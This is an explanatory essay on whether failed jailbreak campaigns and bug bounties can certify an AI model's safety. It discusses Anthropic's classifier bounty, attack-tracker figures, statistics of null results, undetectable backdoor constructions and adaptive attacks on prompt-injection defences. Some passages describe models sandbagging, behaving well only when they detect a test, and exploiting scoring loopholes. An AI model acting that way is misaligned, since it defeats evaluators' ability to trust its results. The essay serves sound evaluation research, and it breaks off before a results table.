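# Can failure to break a published evaluation certify an AI system?

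## What can be broken, and what would a certificate claim?

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do, or what people can get it to do. Developers run evaluations before they release a model and publish the results in safety reports. Government institutes and independent organisations run their own. Many of these tests are adversarial, meaning that testers try to make the system do something its developer says it won't do. If they fail, the developer cites their failure as evidence of safety. A certificate is a statement by a responsible body that a named version of a system has a stated property under stated conditions. A body that issued one because testers had failed would be endorsing the developer's inference from that failure to safety.

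A developer might say that its chat model refuses to help with chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test of such a model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two classifiers. These are additional language models that read users' messages and Claude's answers, and cut off any exchange they score as harmful. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, by the security research nonprofit FAR.AI, lists other safeguards, including training the model to refuse and checking its reasoning before a reply goes out. A jailbreak is a method of getting around such safeguards. Anthropic was worried about universal jailbreaks, single techniques that work across a wide range of forbidden requests, because they would let someone without training get usable answers to one question after another.

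To look for one, Anthropic recruited a red team, a group whose task is to attack the system. Unlike a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions, a red team can adapt to the system it is attacking. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the announcement, reports that Anthropic invited 405 people to a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the flaws they find. Some 183 took an active part. They received ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. After two months and an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody had got all ten questions answered.

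The rules of that exercise, its evaluation protocol, set the property under test, the testers, their access and effort, the scoring, and what counted as a pass. The exercise ended without a break, which is a null result.

### The system, the protocol and the published result

The 183 participants tried to break the system by getting Claude to give help that its safeguards were meant to prevent. Their failure suggests that a universal jailbreak of Claude and its classifiers was hard to find for people of their skill in the time they spent.

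Another adversary might attack the test rather than Claude. Breaking the protocol means getting a system that lacks the tested property to pass. Suppose a developer wants a pass for a model that does help with chemical weapons. If the developer knows the ten questions, it can build a filter that blocks only those questions and their close variants. Red teamers who are paid only for the ten questions may well find nothing. If able people try to break the protocol and fail, they have some reason to think that a pass is hard to fake, but they have learned nothing about whether Claude deserves to pass.

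Protocols can also fail without an attack. In a public demo that Anthropic ran in February 2025, an automated grader judged whether each answer was detailed enough to be harmful by comparing it with the answer of a model without safeguards. Anthropic later found that the grader had refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question. Each refusal could have left a real break unrecorded, although a rerun would have changed only 0.26% of outcomes. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying problem. Testers want to know whether an answer meets the true criterion for harm, but the verdict of a judge, human or machine, is only a proxy for that.

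Testers can also try to break the published result. In an adversarial replication, an independent team repeats the evaluation and tries to overturn the original finding. If the team fails, the original null result probably wasn't due to luck, weak testers or careless grading. But a faithful repetition also repeats any flaws in the rules. For example, a team that reused ten leaked questions would only confirm the pass that the leak had caused.

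The February demo came close to a replication, although Anthropic ran it itself. Over a week, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours in all trying to get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody cleared all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with what Anthropic accepted as a universal jailbreak. It is still true that 183 people found nothing in the bounty, which used different questions and a prototype that Anthropic had since reworked. But the demo disproved the wider conclusion that a reader might have drawn from the bounty, that a model with this kind of guard resists universal jailbreaks.

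### Who the adversary is

A hired tester works within the hours and access that the client grants, and may earn the same fee for finding nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that red teams with limited access or resources often miss bugs. A red team's findings also depend on who is on it, its instructions and the number of attack rounds.

Contests pay entrants for success and can attract a great many people. In a month-long contest with the UK's AI Security Institute, the testing company Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 breaks across 22 models, whose names it hid from the entrants. But entrants decide how long a prize is worth pursuing, and organisers decide who may enter. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) doubled its reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000, but applicants must give their name and affiliation and, once accepted, sign a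 non-disclosure agreement. These requirements presumably keep out the people the safeguards are meant to stop.

The choice of attacker mattered a lot in tests of a later version of Anthropic's classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that bounty participants sent this version 569,000 queries without finding a single jailbreak that answered every target question in detail similar to an unguarded model's. Expert red teamers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. A certificate based on the bounty alone would have been wrong if it had claimed that no such jailbreak existed.

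A rival laboratory would have staff and computing power that few contest entrants have, and a commercial reason to succeed, so its failure should count for more than most. But the public is least likely to hear about this kind of failure, because a company gains little by announcing that it couldn't break a competitor's product.

The developer has the opposite interest, and its natural target is the protocol. This matters because most public data on model safety comes from developers' own tests, as iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* points out. Gaming means raising a test result without improving the property behind it. It can be unintentional, since a model may have seen the questions in training. Outside testers therefore keep some of their material secret. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set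 of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI built with a US government centre. Scale holds the questions back because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, doing better on the test than on the subject.

The model under test can itself undermine the protocol. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) notes that models can strategically underperform on evaluations they detect, which researchers call sandbagging. A sandbagging model would score low on a test of chemical knowledge and look harmless. On a test of refusals, a model could similarly refuse when a conversation resembles a test and help when it doesn't. Either could happen without the developer knowing. Some models already exploit loopholes in the scoring of ordinary tasks. iAfrica reports rates of such cheating from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.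 These figures make it harder to treat the model as a passive object of testing, though they don't measure deception on safety tests.

### From "nobody broke it" to a claim

"Nobody broke it" omits who attacked, which system they attacked, and what would have counted as a break. A fuller claim would be that, in a two-month bounty Anthropic reported in early 2025, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind the prototype classifiers. They knew the ten forbidden questions and could use any jailbreaking technique, but found none that drew out answers to all ten with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. This claim is about resistance to universal jailbreaks in that domain, which is narrower than "refuses to help with chemical weapons".

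Whether an evaluation counts as broken can depend on how a break is defined. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants extracted some harmful information. But when they required answers about as detailed as an unguarded model's, no participant got such answers to more than six of the ten questions. The software developer Simon Willison objected that a jailbreak that worked on only some questions would still show a concerning gap. By his definition, the bounty may well have ended in a break. Both definitions are defensible, because a would-be poisoner may need many correct answers in a row or may be missing just one step.

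Two announcements from the last week of July 2026 seem to conflict if readers see only the headlines. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reported that no model Cisco tested fully resisted attempts to draw out biological-weapons information within five conversational turns. Two days later, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) announced that two leading models "did not fail once". FAR.AI counted universal jailbreaks, which it defined as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. A model could therefore reveal biological-weapons information in Cisco's test and still have no failures in FAR.AI's.

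The system also needs an exact description. One participant in Anthropic's bounty seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a deployment error that let users receive up to 128 tokens (word fragments) after the output classifier had flagged the content. The researchers did not count this against the classifiers, which is fair if the claim is only about classifiers, but it was a break if the claim is about the service people use. The prototype also refused too many harmless questions to be practical, so Anthropic could not readily have sold the version that survived the bounty.

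The conditions of access can make a test harder or easier than a real attack. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) asked entrants for a single prompt that would get the model to answer all ten questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation, but a real attacker could use several prompts. The public demo of Claude was in some ways easier than a real attack. Its grader told participants immediately whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try the chemistry to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have watched for repeat offenders and patched the weakness.

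The claim should include the date because new jailbreaks appear after the test ends. For this reason, the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* ask developers to plan regular reassessments. They also ask developers to begin by stating what their safeguards must prevent, ideally along with their assumptions and the threat actors they considered. If developers do this before testing starts, they cannot quietly change what counts as a break afterwards.

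Even a fully detailed sentence about the bounty only describes what happened. Chouldechova and colleagues separate such descriptive claims from inferential claims, which generalise beyond the cases observed, and evaluative claims, such as that one system is safer than another. A certificate has to make at least an inferential claim, since its readers care about attacks that nobody has tried yet. That inference needs its own argument. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults one company for promising to red-team its security measures without making a case that the measures would be sufficient. The UK institute was similarly cautious about its early work and, according to the trade association techUK (2024), did not intend its evaluations as stamps of "safe" or "unsafe".

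### Ordinary use and capable attackers

A null result can be used to support two kinds of claim. An average-case claim puts an upper limit on how often the system fails over some range of uses, for instance fewer than one conversation in a hundred. A worst-case claim is that no capable attacker can make the system fail.

Sampling is well suited to measuring a model's average behavior. Kaur calculates that a model that gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts would have less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 independent prompts without giving one. A clean run of 299 is therefore decent evidence that the rate is below 1% for similar prompts scored the same way. If the prompts came from ordinary users, the bound applies only to the kinds of prompts they send, which rarely concern nerve agents.

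Attackers choose their prompts rather than sampling them at random, so a low average success rate can be misleading. Participants in the Claude demo had more than 300,000 chat interactions and produced one accepted universal jailbreak. Whoever has that jailbreak can reuse it and share it, and everyone else's failed attempts are irrelevant to that person.

Some published figures fall between the two kinds of claim. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, both tested in November 2026. These are averages too, but over attacks rather than ordinary conversations. If attempts were independent, fifty of them at 1.4% would give an attacker about an even chance of at least one break. Real attempts aren't independent. Attackers learn from their failures,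 which raises their chance of success, but a good safeguard may stop a whole family of similar attacks at once, which lowers it.

No number of failed attacks is enough for a certificate to make the worst-case claim that a system "cannot be jailbroken", and one reproducible success refutes it. As Kaur explains, when the harmful behaviour is rare enough, a model that can produce it is almost as likely to have a clean record as one that can't.

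A claim about a limited attacker is more promising. FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each model. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* reports that finding a universal jailbreak this way cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and about $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, and FAR.AI infers that finding one would cost more than $14,200. That figure applies to an attacker who uses these public techniques and FAR.AI's tools. It doesn't estimate the cost of attacks that use other techniques, and FAR.AI calls the standard it published alongside the results "a floor, not a ceiling".

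## How much evidence is a failed attack?

FAR.AI searched for a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol and found none, so readers had reason to trust the model's safeguards somewhat more. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the size of the change. Here, a system is "unsafe" if it has the flaw that testers are looking for, and "acceptable" if it doesn't or has it only to a tolerable degree. The odds on "unsafe" are the probability that the system is unsafe divided by the probability that it is acceptable, so a reader who thinks the two equally likely has odds of 1.

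Let q₁ be the chance that one trial finds a break in an unsafe system, and q₀ the chance that the same trial finds one in an acceptable system. A trial on an unsafe system comes up empty with probability 1 − q₁, and n independent trials all come up empty with probability (1 − q₁)ⁿ. For an acceptable system the figure is (1 − q₀)ⁿ. Under Bayes' rule, the reader multiplies the old odds by the ratio of these two probabilities:

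posterior odds = prior odds × ((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))ⁿ

Kaur gives the example of a campaign that would break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall to one ninth of what they were, because it fails against 10% of unsafe systems and 90% of acceptable ones. A reader who began with even odds would then put the chance that the system is unsafe at 10%. A reader who began 90% sure that it was unsafe would only come down to 50%, even though both readers agree about the test. The issuer of a certificate can therefore report how far a failed campaign should move the odds, but can't say how probable it is that the system is safe without choosing a starting probability for every reader.

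Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed. This is at best an estimate of q₁, but the ratio also depends on q₀. A trial can find a "break" in an acceptable system if the grader marks harmless answers as harmful, or if the standard for "acceptable" allows occasional lapses. When q₁ and q₀ are both 0.9, the ratio is 1 and a failed attack provides no evidence. With q₁ at 0.9 and q₀ at 0.85, five failed campaigns in a row cut the odds by a factor of about 7.6, less than the ninefold cut from one failure in Kaur's first example. So a team that breaks nine systems in ten may have an excellent method, or it may have a grader that wrongly reports many breaks. Finding out requires testing the method on a system known to have the flaw (a positive control) and on a sound one. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such controls, but almost none publish how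 often their testers succeed against them.

### What a clean run rules out

Testers who don't know q₁ can still work out which failure rates would make their clean result surprising. If a system fails on a share p of trials, the probability that n independent trials are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. At any higher failure rate, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) set out this "rule of three" for doctors. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons for any series of more than 30 operations. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a particular complication can claim, with 95% confidence, only that its rate is below about 3%.

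The same arithmetic applies to prompts. Kaur's 299 prompts without a harmful answer rule out a 1% harm rate at the 5% level, and ruling out a 0.1% rate takes 2,995. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has only 520. A model that gives a harmful answer to 0.1% of such requests would have a 59.4% chance of completing the whole set without one. It would still have a 12% chance of doing so on the largest of the eight test suites that Kaur reviewed, which has 2,100 prompts.

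Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint from the research group of APIsec, a security firm. Its mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and anyone can check the 59.4% by raising 0.999 to the power of 520. The harm rates are assumptions, based partly on published estimates, so the results show what a test of a given size could detect but not how often any real model fails.

People easily misread the 95% attached to such a bound as the probability that the true rate lies below it. Calculating that probability requires a prior, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts should use one that contains what they actually know. When no events have occurred, supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting conclusions, and an upper bound chosen out of caution can distort later calculations. Suppose one model has no failures in 30 trials, which gives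 an upper bound of about 10%, and another has 50 failures in 1,000 trials, a rate of 5%. A regulator who treats the upper bound as an estimate would conclude that the model with no failures is more dangerous.

To calculate the update, Kaur compares a worrying harm rate with an acceptable rate half as high. If the worrying rate is 1%, then 520 prompts with no harmful answers cut the odds that the model has that rate by a factor of about 14. A single harmful answer among the 520 would still favour the lower rate, by a factor of about seven, because a model with a 1% rate should have produced about five. This applies only to claims about rates, not to worst-case claims. If the worrying rate is 0.1%, 520 prompts with no harmful answers multiply the odds by 0.77, so a reader who started at even odds would still see about a 44% chance that the model has the worrying rate.

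How far the odds should fall depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times as bad as delaying unnecessarily. That regulator should wait until the odds fall to one in a hundred, which takes 915 clean prompts if the worrying rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. For even rarer harms, Kaur advises laboratories to stop asking for bigger benchmarks and look for another kind of evidence.

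### What counts as one trial

These figures all assume that trials are independent, but test prompts seldom are. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. Statisticians often correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a family of related prompts and ρ is the correlation within families. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The bound after a clean run rises from about 0.6% to about 2%, although Kaur cautions that the correction is approximate.

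Published results don't always make clear what was counted. In tests of Claude 2, an older model, Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts had drawn a response worse than a standard refusal. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the report didn't include the number of bad responses. Readers therefore can't calculate the share of responses that were bad, which is the rate that matters to users.

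A human attacker's trials depend on one another even more. An expert who sends a model a hundred prompts reads each refusal and adjusts the next attempt. If the expert's basic idea is wrong, all hundred may fail for the same reason, and if it is right, the later prompts get closer to a break. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as one trial. Sending more prompts raises q₁, because a longer campaign has a better chance of finding a break, but n remains 1 until a different operator starts from scratch, without the first operator's notes.

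Counting the prompts separately can make a weak result look overwhelming. Suppose that acceptable systems never break and that each prompt has a 5% chance of breaking an unsafe one. If the expert's hundred failed prompts were independent trials, they would cut the odds that the system is unsafe by a factor of nearly 170. But if the campaign as a whole has a 50% chance of breaking an unsafe system, the true factor is 2. Kaur considers this the most likely way for evaluators to misapply the formula in their own favour.

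When campaigns are the unit of analysis, n is usually small. If ten independent campaigns all fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability that another would succeed is about 26%. (The rule of three gives 30%, but it is inaccurate for so few trials.) Lowering the bound to 1% would take 299 campaigns without a break, more than any laboratory is likely to commission. A small number of failed campaigns is persuasive only when testers have good reason to believe that q₁ is high.

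### When every team misses the same thing

Suppose that they do, and that each campaign has an even chance of breaking an unsafe system and never breaks an acceptable one (q₁ = 0.5, q₀ = 0). A reader starts from even odds, and ten campaigns fail. If the campaigns were independent, the odds that the system is unsafe would fall by a factor of 1,024, leaving a probability of about 0.1%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that, if the system is unsafe, its flaw lies where none of the teams will look, perhaps because they all trained on the same public techniques or had the same restricted access. In that case, all ten are certain to fail. The chance of ten failures against an unsafe system is then 0.1 + 0.9/1,024, or about 0.101, and the chance that the system is unsafe falls only to about 9%.

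| Failed campaigns | Chance of "unsafe" if teams are independent | Chance of "unsafe" with a 10% risk of a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 4 | 5.9% | 14% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 9.1% |

After the first few campaigns, further failures barely change the odds. However many teams try, the odds can't fall by more than a factor of ten, which is one divided by the probability of the blind spot. More campaigns by similar teams would not lower this floor, but halving the probability of the blind spot, say by hiring a team with different methods and deeper access, would lower it from about 9% to just under 5%.

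The 10% figure is invented, but different kinds of attackers do miss different things, as the bounty participants and the expert red teamers did with Anthropic's later classifiers. If a model recognised tests and behaved well during them, all attackers would share a blind spot. Kaur notes that if a model adopts a single policy whenever it infers that it is under test, that policy limits what tests can reveal, however many are run. Hiding bad behaviour during tests would also make a measured q₁ too optimistic, because the positive control may not be hiding anything.

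### Prizes that nobody claims

In the 1990s, companies offered rewards to anyone who could break their encryption or firewalls, and took an unclaimed reward as proof of security. In *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*, Schneier (1998) called this a terrible way to demonstrate security and gave three reasons, each of which corresponds to a problem with q₁ or n.

He complained that the rules were unfair. Cryptanalysts, who look for weaknesses in ciphers, normally assume that an attacker knows everything except the secret key, and they count even a partial weakness as a result. Contest organisers often hid the algorithm and accepted only one kind of success. Such rules lower q₁, because a badly flawed system can survive if the rules block the ways people would find its flaws.

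This happened with FEAL, an encryption algorithm from the 1980s. Its designers published an encrypted file and offered a prize to the first person to recover the original text. Nobody won, but cryptographers broke FEAL repeatedly, first with differential cryptanalysis, which studies how changes in a message alter its encrypted form, and then with linear cryptanalysis and other statistical methods. The contest's single encrypted file gave analysts little to apply these methods to. By Schneier's account, everyone now agrees that the algorithm was badly flawed.

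His objection that nobody controls the analysis concerns n, the number of independent, competent campaigns. If ten people each spend 100 hours on a contest, the organiser can't assume they have contributed 1,000 hours of analysis, because they may all have tried the same things or may not have been competent. Organisers can count registrations, but n could still be close to zero.

Schneier also thought prizes were poor incentives. A $10,000 prize covered two weeks' work at $125 an hour, which he considered a conservative rate for a competent cryptanalyst in 1998, and the analyst might find nothing or lose the race to somebody else. The best people would rather do paid work or publish papers. Their absence lowers q₁ for the campaigns that take place. In Anthropic's first bounty, the active participants averaged only about 16 hours each.

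Schneier illustrated this with an imaginary offer of $10,000 to the first person to break into his house and steal a book. If nobody claimed the prize, perhaps no capable burglar had heard of it, or perhaps one had broken in and decided to come back when there was something worth more to steal. So a contest can end without a reported break even though someone has broken the system. Similarly, a powerful jailbreak could be worth more if kept secret than the bounty pays.

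People can also disagree about what was broken in a contest. *Gimmicks Won't Protect Your Digital Assets from Being Copied* (Schneier, 2001) discusses a music-industry group's challenge to break six copy-protection technologies. Researchers claimed to have broken four, and the group conceded two. Schneier asked why anyone should trust the others even if the group was right, since nobody knew whether skilled people had tried to break them.

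Schneier did allow exceptions. He thought the challenges set by the company RSA, which paid people to factor large numbers or find keys by brute force, were fair and useful because researchers already wanted to work on those problems. He also accepted the competition to choose the Advanced Encryption Standard, in which he expected people to spend several years analyzing fifteen published candidates. His own company published its candidate, Twofish, in full and offered $10,000 for the best critical analysis of it, even if that analysis fell well short of a break. These contests avoid most of his objections, since entrants have full information and a reason to do careful work. Even so, he judged trustworthiness by how much analysis people had done, whether or not there had been a contest.

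Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, was more optimistic about what an unclaimed reward shows. He proposed measuring security by the cost to break, the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability. A developer can put a lower bound on this cost by offering a fixed reward for every distinct vulnerability and repairing each one until the reports stop. Anyone who thinks they can find another for less than the reward has a reason to try, and to sell it to the developer rather than to a criminal who offers less. If the reports have stopped at a reward of $100,000, Schechter would conclude that a break costs at least that much. His example was RSA, whose rewards of up to $200,000 put a "reassuring lower bound" on the cost of breaking its keys.

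Schechter's inference works only if skilled people know about the reward, trust the developer to pay and can afford to do the work before they are paid. A prize paid only to the first finder gives a weaker bound. Someone who sees a one-in-five chance of winning $50,000 has no financial reason to spend more than $10,000 on the attempt, so an unclaimed prize supports a bound of $10,000 rather than $50,000. Schechter avoids part of this problem by paying for every vulnerability. To keep the developer from overpaying, he suggested starting with a small reward and raising it over time. In *Bug Auctions*, Ozment (2004) later analysed this scheme as a form of auction.

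A reliable minimum cost to break a system still has to be compared with what the attacker stands to gain. Schechter suggests that a system that costs $1,000 to break can protect $100 from a thief, but not if the thief can spread the cost over ten or more thefts. A universal jailbreak can be reused, so its cost can be spread in the same way. An attacker who wants a weapon rather than a profit may also be willing to pay far more than any bounty.

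### Can observation support a claim of security?

The philosopher Karl Popper held that scientists can never prove a general theory by observation but can refute one. He called a theory corroborated if it survives serious attempts at refutation. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that security claims should also develop through counterexamples, and adds that the philosopher Imre Lakatos thought even mathematical theorems develop this way. In these terms, Anthropic's first bounty corroborated the claim that its classifiers stop universal jailbreaks, and the public demo refuted it.

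But Popper denied that corroboration makes a theory probable, and treated it as a report on past performance. Users of a certificate want to know about future attacks. On a strictly Popperian view, they learn only that the claim hasn't failed yet, which they already knew.

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, sets a stricter standard. She holds that a claim has passed a severe test only if the test would very probably have given a worse result had the claim been false. In the notation used here, that probability is 1 − (1 − q₁)ⁿ. It is about 95% for 299 clean prompts and the claim that a model's harm rate is below 1%. It is only about 41% for 520 clean prompts and the claim that the rate is below 0.1%, so the second claim has barely been tested, despite the longer run. Mayo rejects prior odds, so testers who use her standard don't have to choose them, but they still need to know q₁.

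Severity also helps describe the shared blind spot more clearly. On average, the ten campaigns in the example would have caught an unsafe system about 90% of the time, but they had no chance of catching a flaw inside the blind spot. The claim that passed a severe test is therefore only that the system has no flaw of the kinds these teams can find, and a certificate worded that way would claim much less than "safe".

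Herley (2016), a computer security researcher at Microsoft, defines a secure system in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* as one that will avoid bad outcomes. A successful attack shows that a system isn't secure, but no period without attacks can show that it is, because the bad outcome may not have happened yet. Herley had used a six-character lower-case password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which doesn't refute the claim that someone will guess it one day.

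Herley concludes from this that nobody can refute the claim that a measure is necessary for security, because that would take a system that lacks the measure and is known to be secure. For example, no experiment could refute the claim that every model without classifiers like Anthropic's is insecure. One successful attack, however, is enough to refute the claim that a measure is sufficient. As a result, Herley argues, new attacks give people reasons to add defences, but no observation gives them a reason to remove one.

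Evidence can count both for and against a probabilistic claim, which Herley's argument rules out for an unqualified claim of security. Herley's central proposition holds "unless an interval is specified", and a claim about a rate can be just as definite as a claim about a period. For example, the claim might be that a model gives harmful answers to fewer than 1% of prompts drawn from a stated collection. A dozen harmful answers in 299 would count heavily against it, and none in 299 would count heavily against the opposite claim, that the rate is 1% or more. Neither result would be a strict refutation, because a run of any length can be a fluke, so testers have to decide beforehand how improbable a result must be before they reject a claim.

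Herley considers probabilistic methods very useful once analysts assume realistic limits on attackers' knowledge and resources. Schneier (2016), in *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, called Herley's thesis "both true and not true". He agreed that cryptographers can never declare an algorithm secure and can only say that clever people have spent many hours failing to break it. But he thought analysts could compare the cost-effectiveness of different defences. Herley agreed in the comments, and complained that people too easily defend a useless measure by invoking "a sufficiently motivated attacker". Nobody can say how much motivation is sufficient, so no evidence can count against the measure.

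Avoiding this problem means the claim no longer covers the worst case. It holds only for prompts like those in the collection or, if it concerns future campaigns, for attackers like the teams that were tested. A claim can avoid both restrictions by setting a date, for example that nobody will find a universal jailbreak of a named model before the end of the year. If the year passes without a break, and somebody would have noticed one, the claim turns out to be true, but the certificate has expired by the time this is known.

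### Flaws that no efficient tester can find

In the cases so far, q₁ was low because of the testers or the rules, and more skill, time or access might raise it. In some systems, none of these would help. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. In its hypothetical example, a bank hires an outside company to train a classifier for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's decision by altering an application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. The model performs well when the bank tests it on ordinary applications.

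Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient tester can tell such a model from one trained honestly. A tester is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The proofs cover three constructions, which differ in what the tester is allowed to see.

| Construction | Models covered | What the tester can see | Assumption |
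|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signatures | Any classifier | Only the answers to queries | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) |
| Random Fourier features | Networks with one hidden layer of cosine units, trained by this method | Everything, including weights, training data and the random numbers used | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard in the worst case |
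| Random ReLU networks | Networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron | Everything, as above | Finding a hidden sparse pattern in random data is hard, which follows from the "planted clique" conjecture about random graphs |

The signature construction uses digital signatures, which normally prove who sent a message. The altered model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the hidden mechanism sets the output. Otherwise the model behaves exactly as it did before. Only the holder of the secret key can feasibly produce a valid signature, so a tester could send queries for years without triggering the mechanism. A tester who can read the model's code may well notice the signature check, because this construction doesn't hide it, but still can't feasibly find an input on which the altered model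 and the original differ.

With random Fourier features, the tester can inspect everything and still find no evidence of tampering. This training method begins by drawing random numbers. The malicious company draws them from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern, then runs the normal training procedure on the normal data. Adding the secret to any input reverses the model's answer. In this version, though, anyone who sees one altered input next to its original can work out the secret and use it on other inputs.

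In the formula, q₁ and q₀ are practically equal for every efficient test of such a model, so the ratio stays at almost exactly 1 for any feasible n. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a serious obstacle to certifying robustness, since the certifier could not distinguish a model that no small change can fool from one that a key-holder can fool on every input.

The proofs assume a malicious trainer and don't cover ordinary jailbreaks, which people often find. The constructions that withstand full inspection cover only simple networks, and the researchers leave open whether those backdoors would survive the further training that developers usually do. The signature backdoor can survive it, because the trainer can rewrite any network so that this kind of training leaves its weights unchanged.

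The proofs do not rule out every defence. A client could supply the random numbers and demand proof that the trainer had used them correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues also analyse a defence that averages the model's answers over slightly altered copies of each input. This neutralises any backdoor that relies on changes smaller than a known size, so the client need not know whether one is present. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, depending on the properties of the correct answers the model was meant to learn. Someone who relied on these methods would be trusting a proof or a controlled training process, and a failed search for a backdoor would add almost no further assurance.

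Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, narrows the threat by considering attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training can teach the model a secret rule from those examples, a defender with full access to the model and equally many labelled examples can learn the rule by repeating the training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it. In experiments on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, Kaneko found no working backdoor that the defender couldn't reconstruct. This doesn't contradict the 2022 proofs, in which the attacker tampers with the random numbers or with the model itself. The result also assumes the defender has examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and a red team that has found nothing has no such examples.

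## What happened when AI defences that had survived testing were attacked again?

Researchers have repeatedly broken AI defences that had passed their developers' own tests, usually without needing a planted backdoor. The early cases involved image classifiers. An adversarial example is an image altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. Attackers usually find the alteration by following the gradient, a calculation of which small changes would most increase the classifier's error. In *Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-attacked published defences and found that some had only made the gradient hard to use, which stopped the standard attack but left the classifiers easy to fool. Tramèr and colleagues re-attacked a further set of defences in 2020.

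Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) look back on this work in *The Attacker Moves Second* and write that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences. Classifiers held up better when researchers trained them against attacks that they kept optimising during training, but this made them meaningfully robust only to the kinds of attack used in training.

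### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, thought researchers had forgotten these lessons when they turned to language models. In October 2025 they reported new attacks on twelve recent defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Some of the defences are meant to stop jailbreaks, and others are meant to stop prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider hides in an email or web page so that an AI agent will follow them while working for someone else.

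Three of the defences add protective wording to the prompt, and three train the model on examples of attacks. Four use a separate detector to screen the model's input. The last two, Data Sentinel and MELON, run a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

For each defence, the team picked the attack it thought most likely to succeed. The automated attacks all repeatedly proposed an input, scored the defended system's response, and used the score to propose a better input. In one version, the researchers gave an attacker model the methods section of the paper that described the defence, then trained the model on its own successes. In another, a language model rewrote the most promising earlier attempts, using up to 800 queries per scenario. These are adaptive attacks, meaning they are designed against the particular defence under test, but their underlying ideas were not new.

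The researchers tested eight of the defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out simulated office and travel tasks. AgentDojo's own prompt injections come from a fixed template. For seven of these defences, the table shows how often the template and the adaptive search each succeeded, and how many ordinary tasks the defended agent could still complete.

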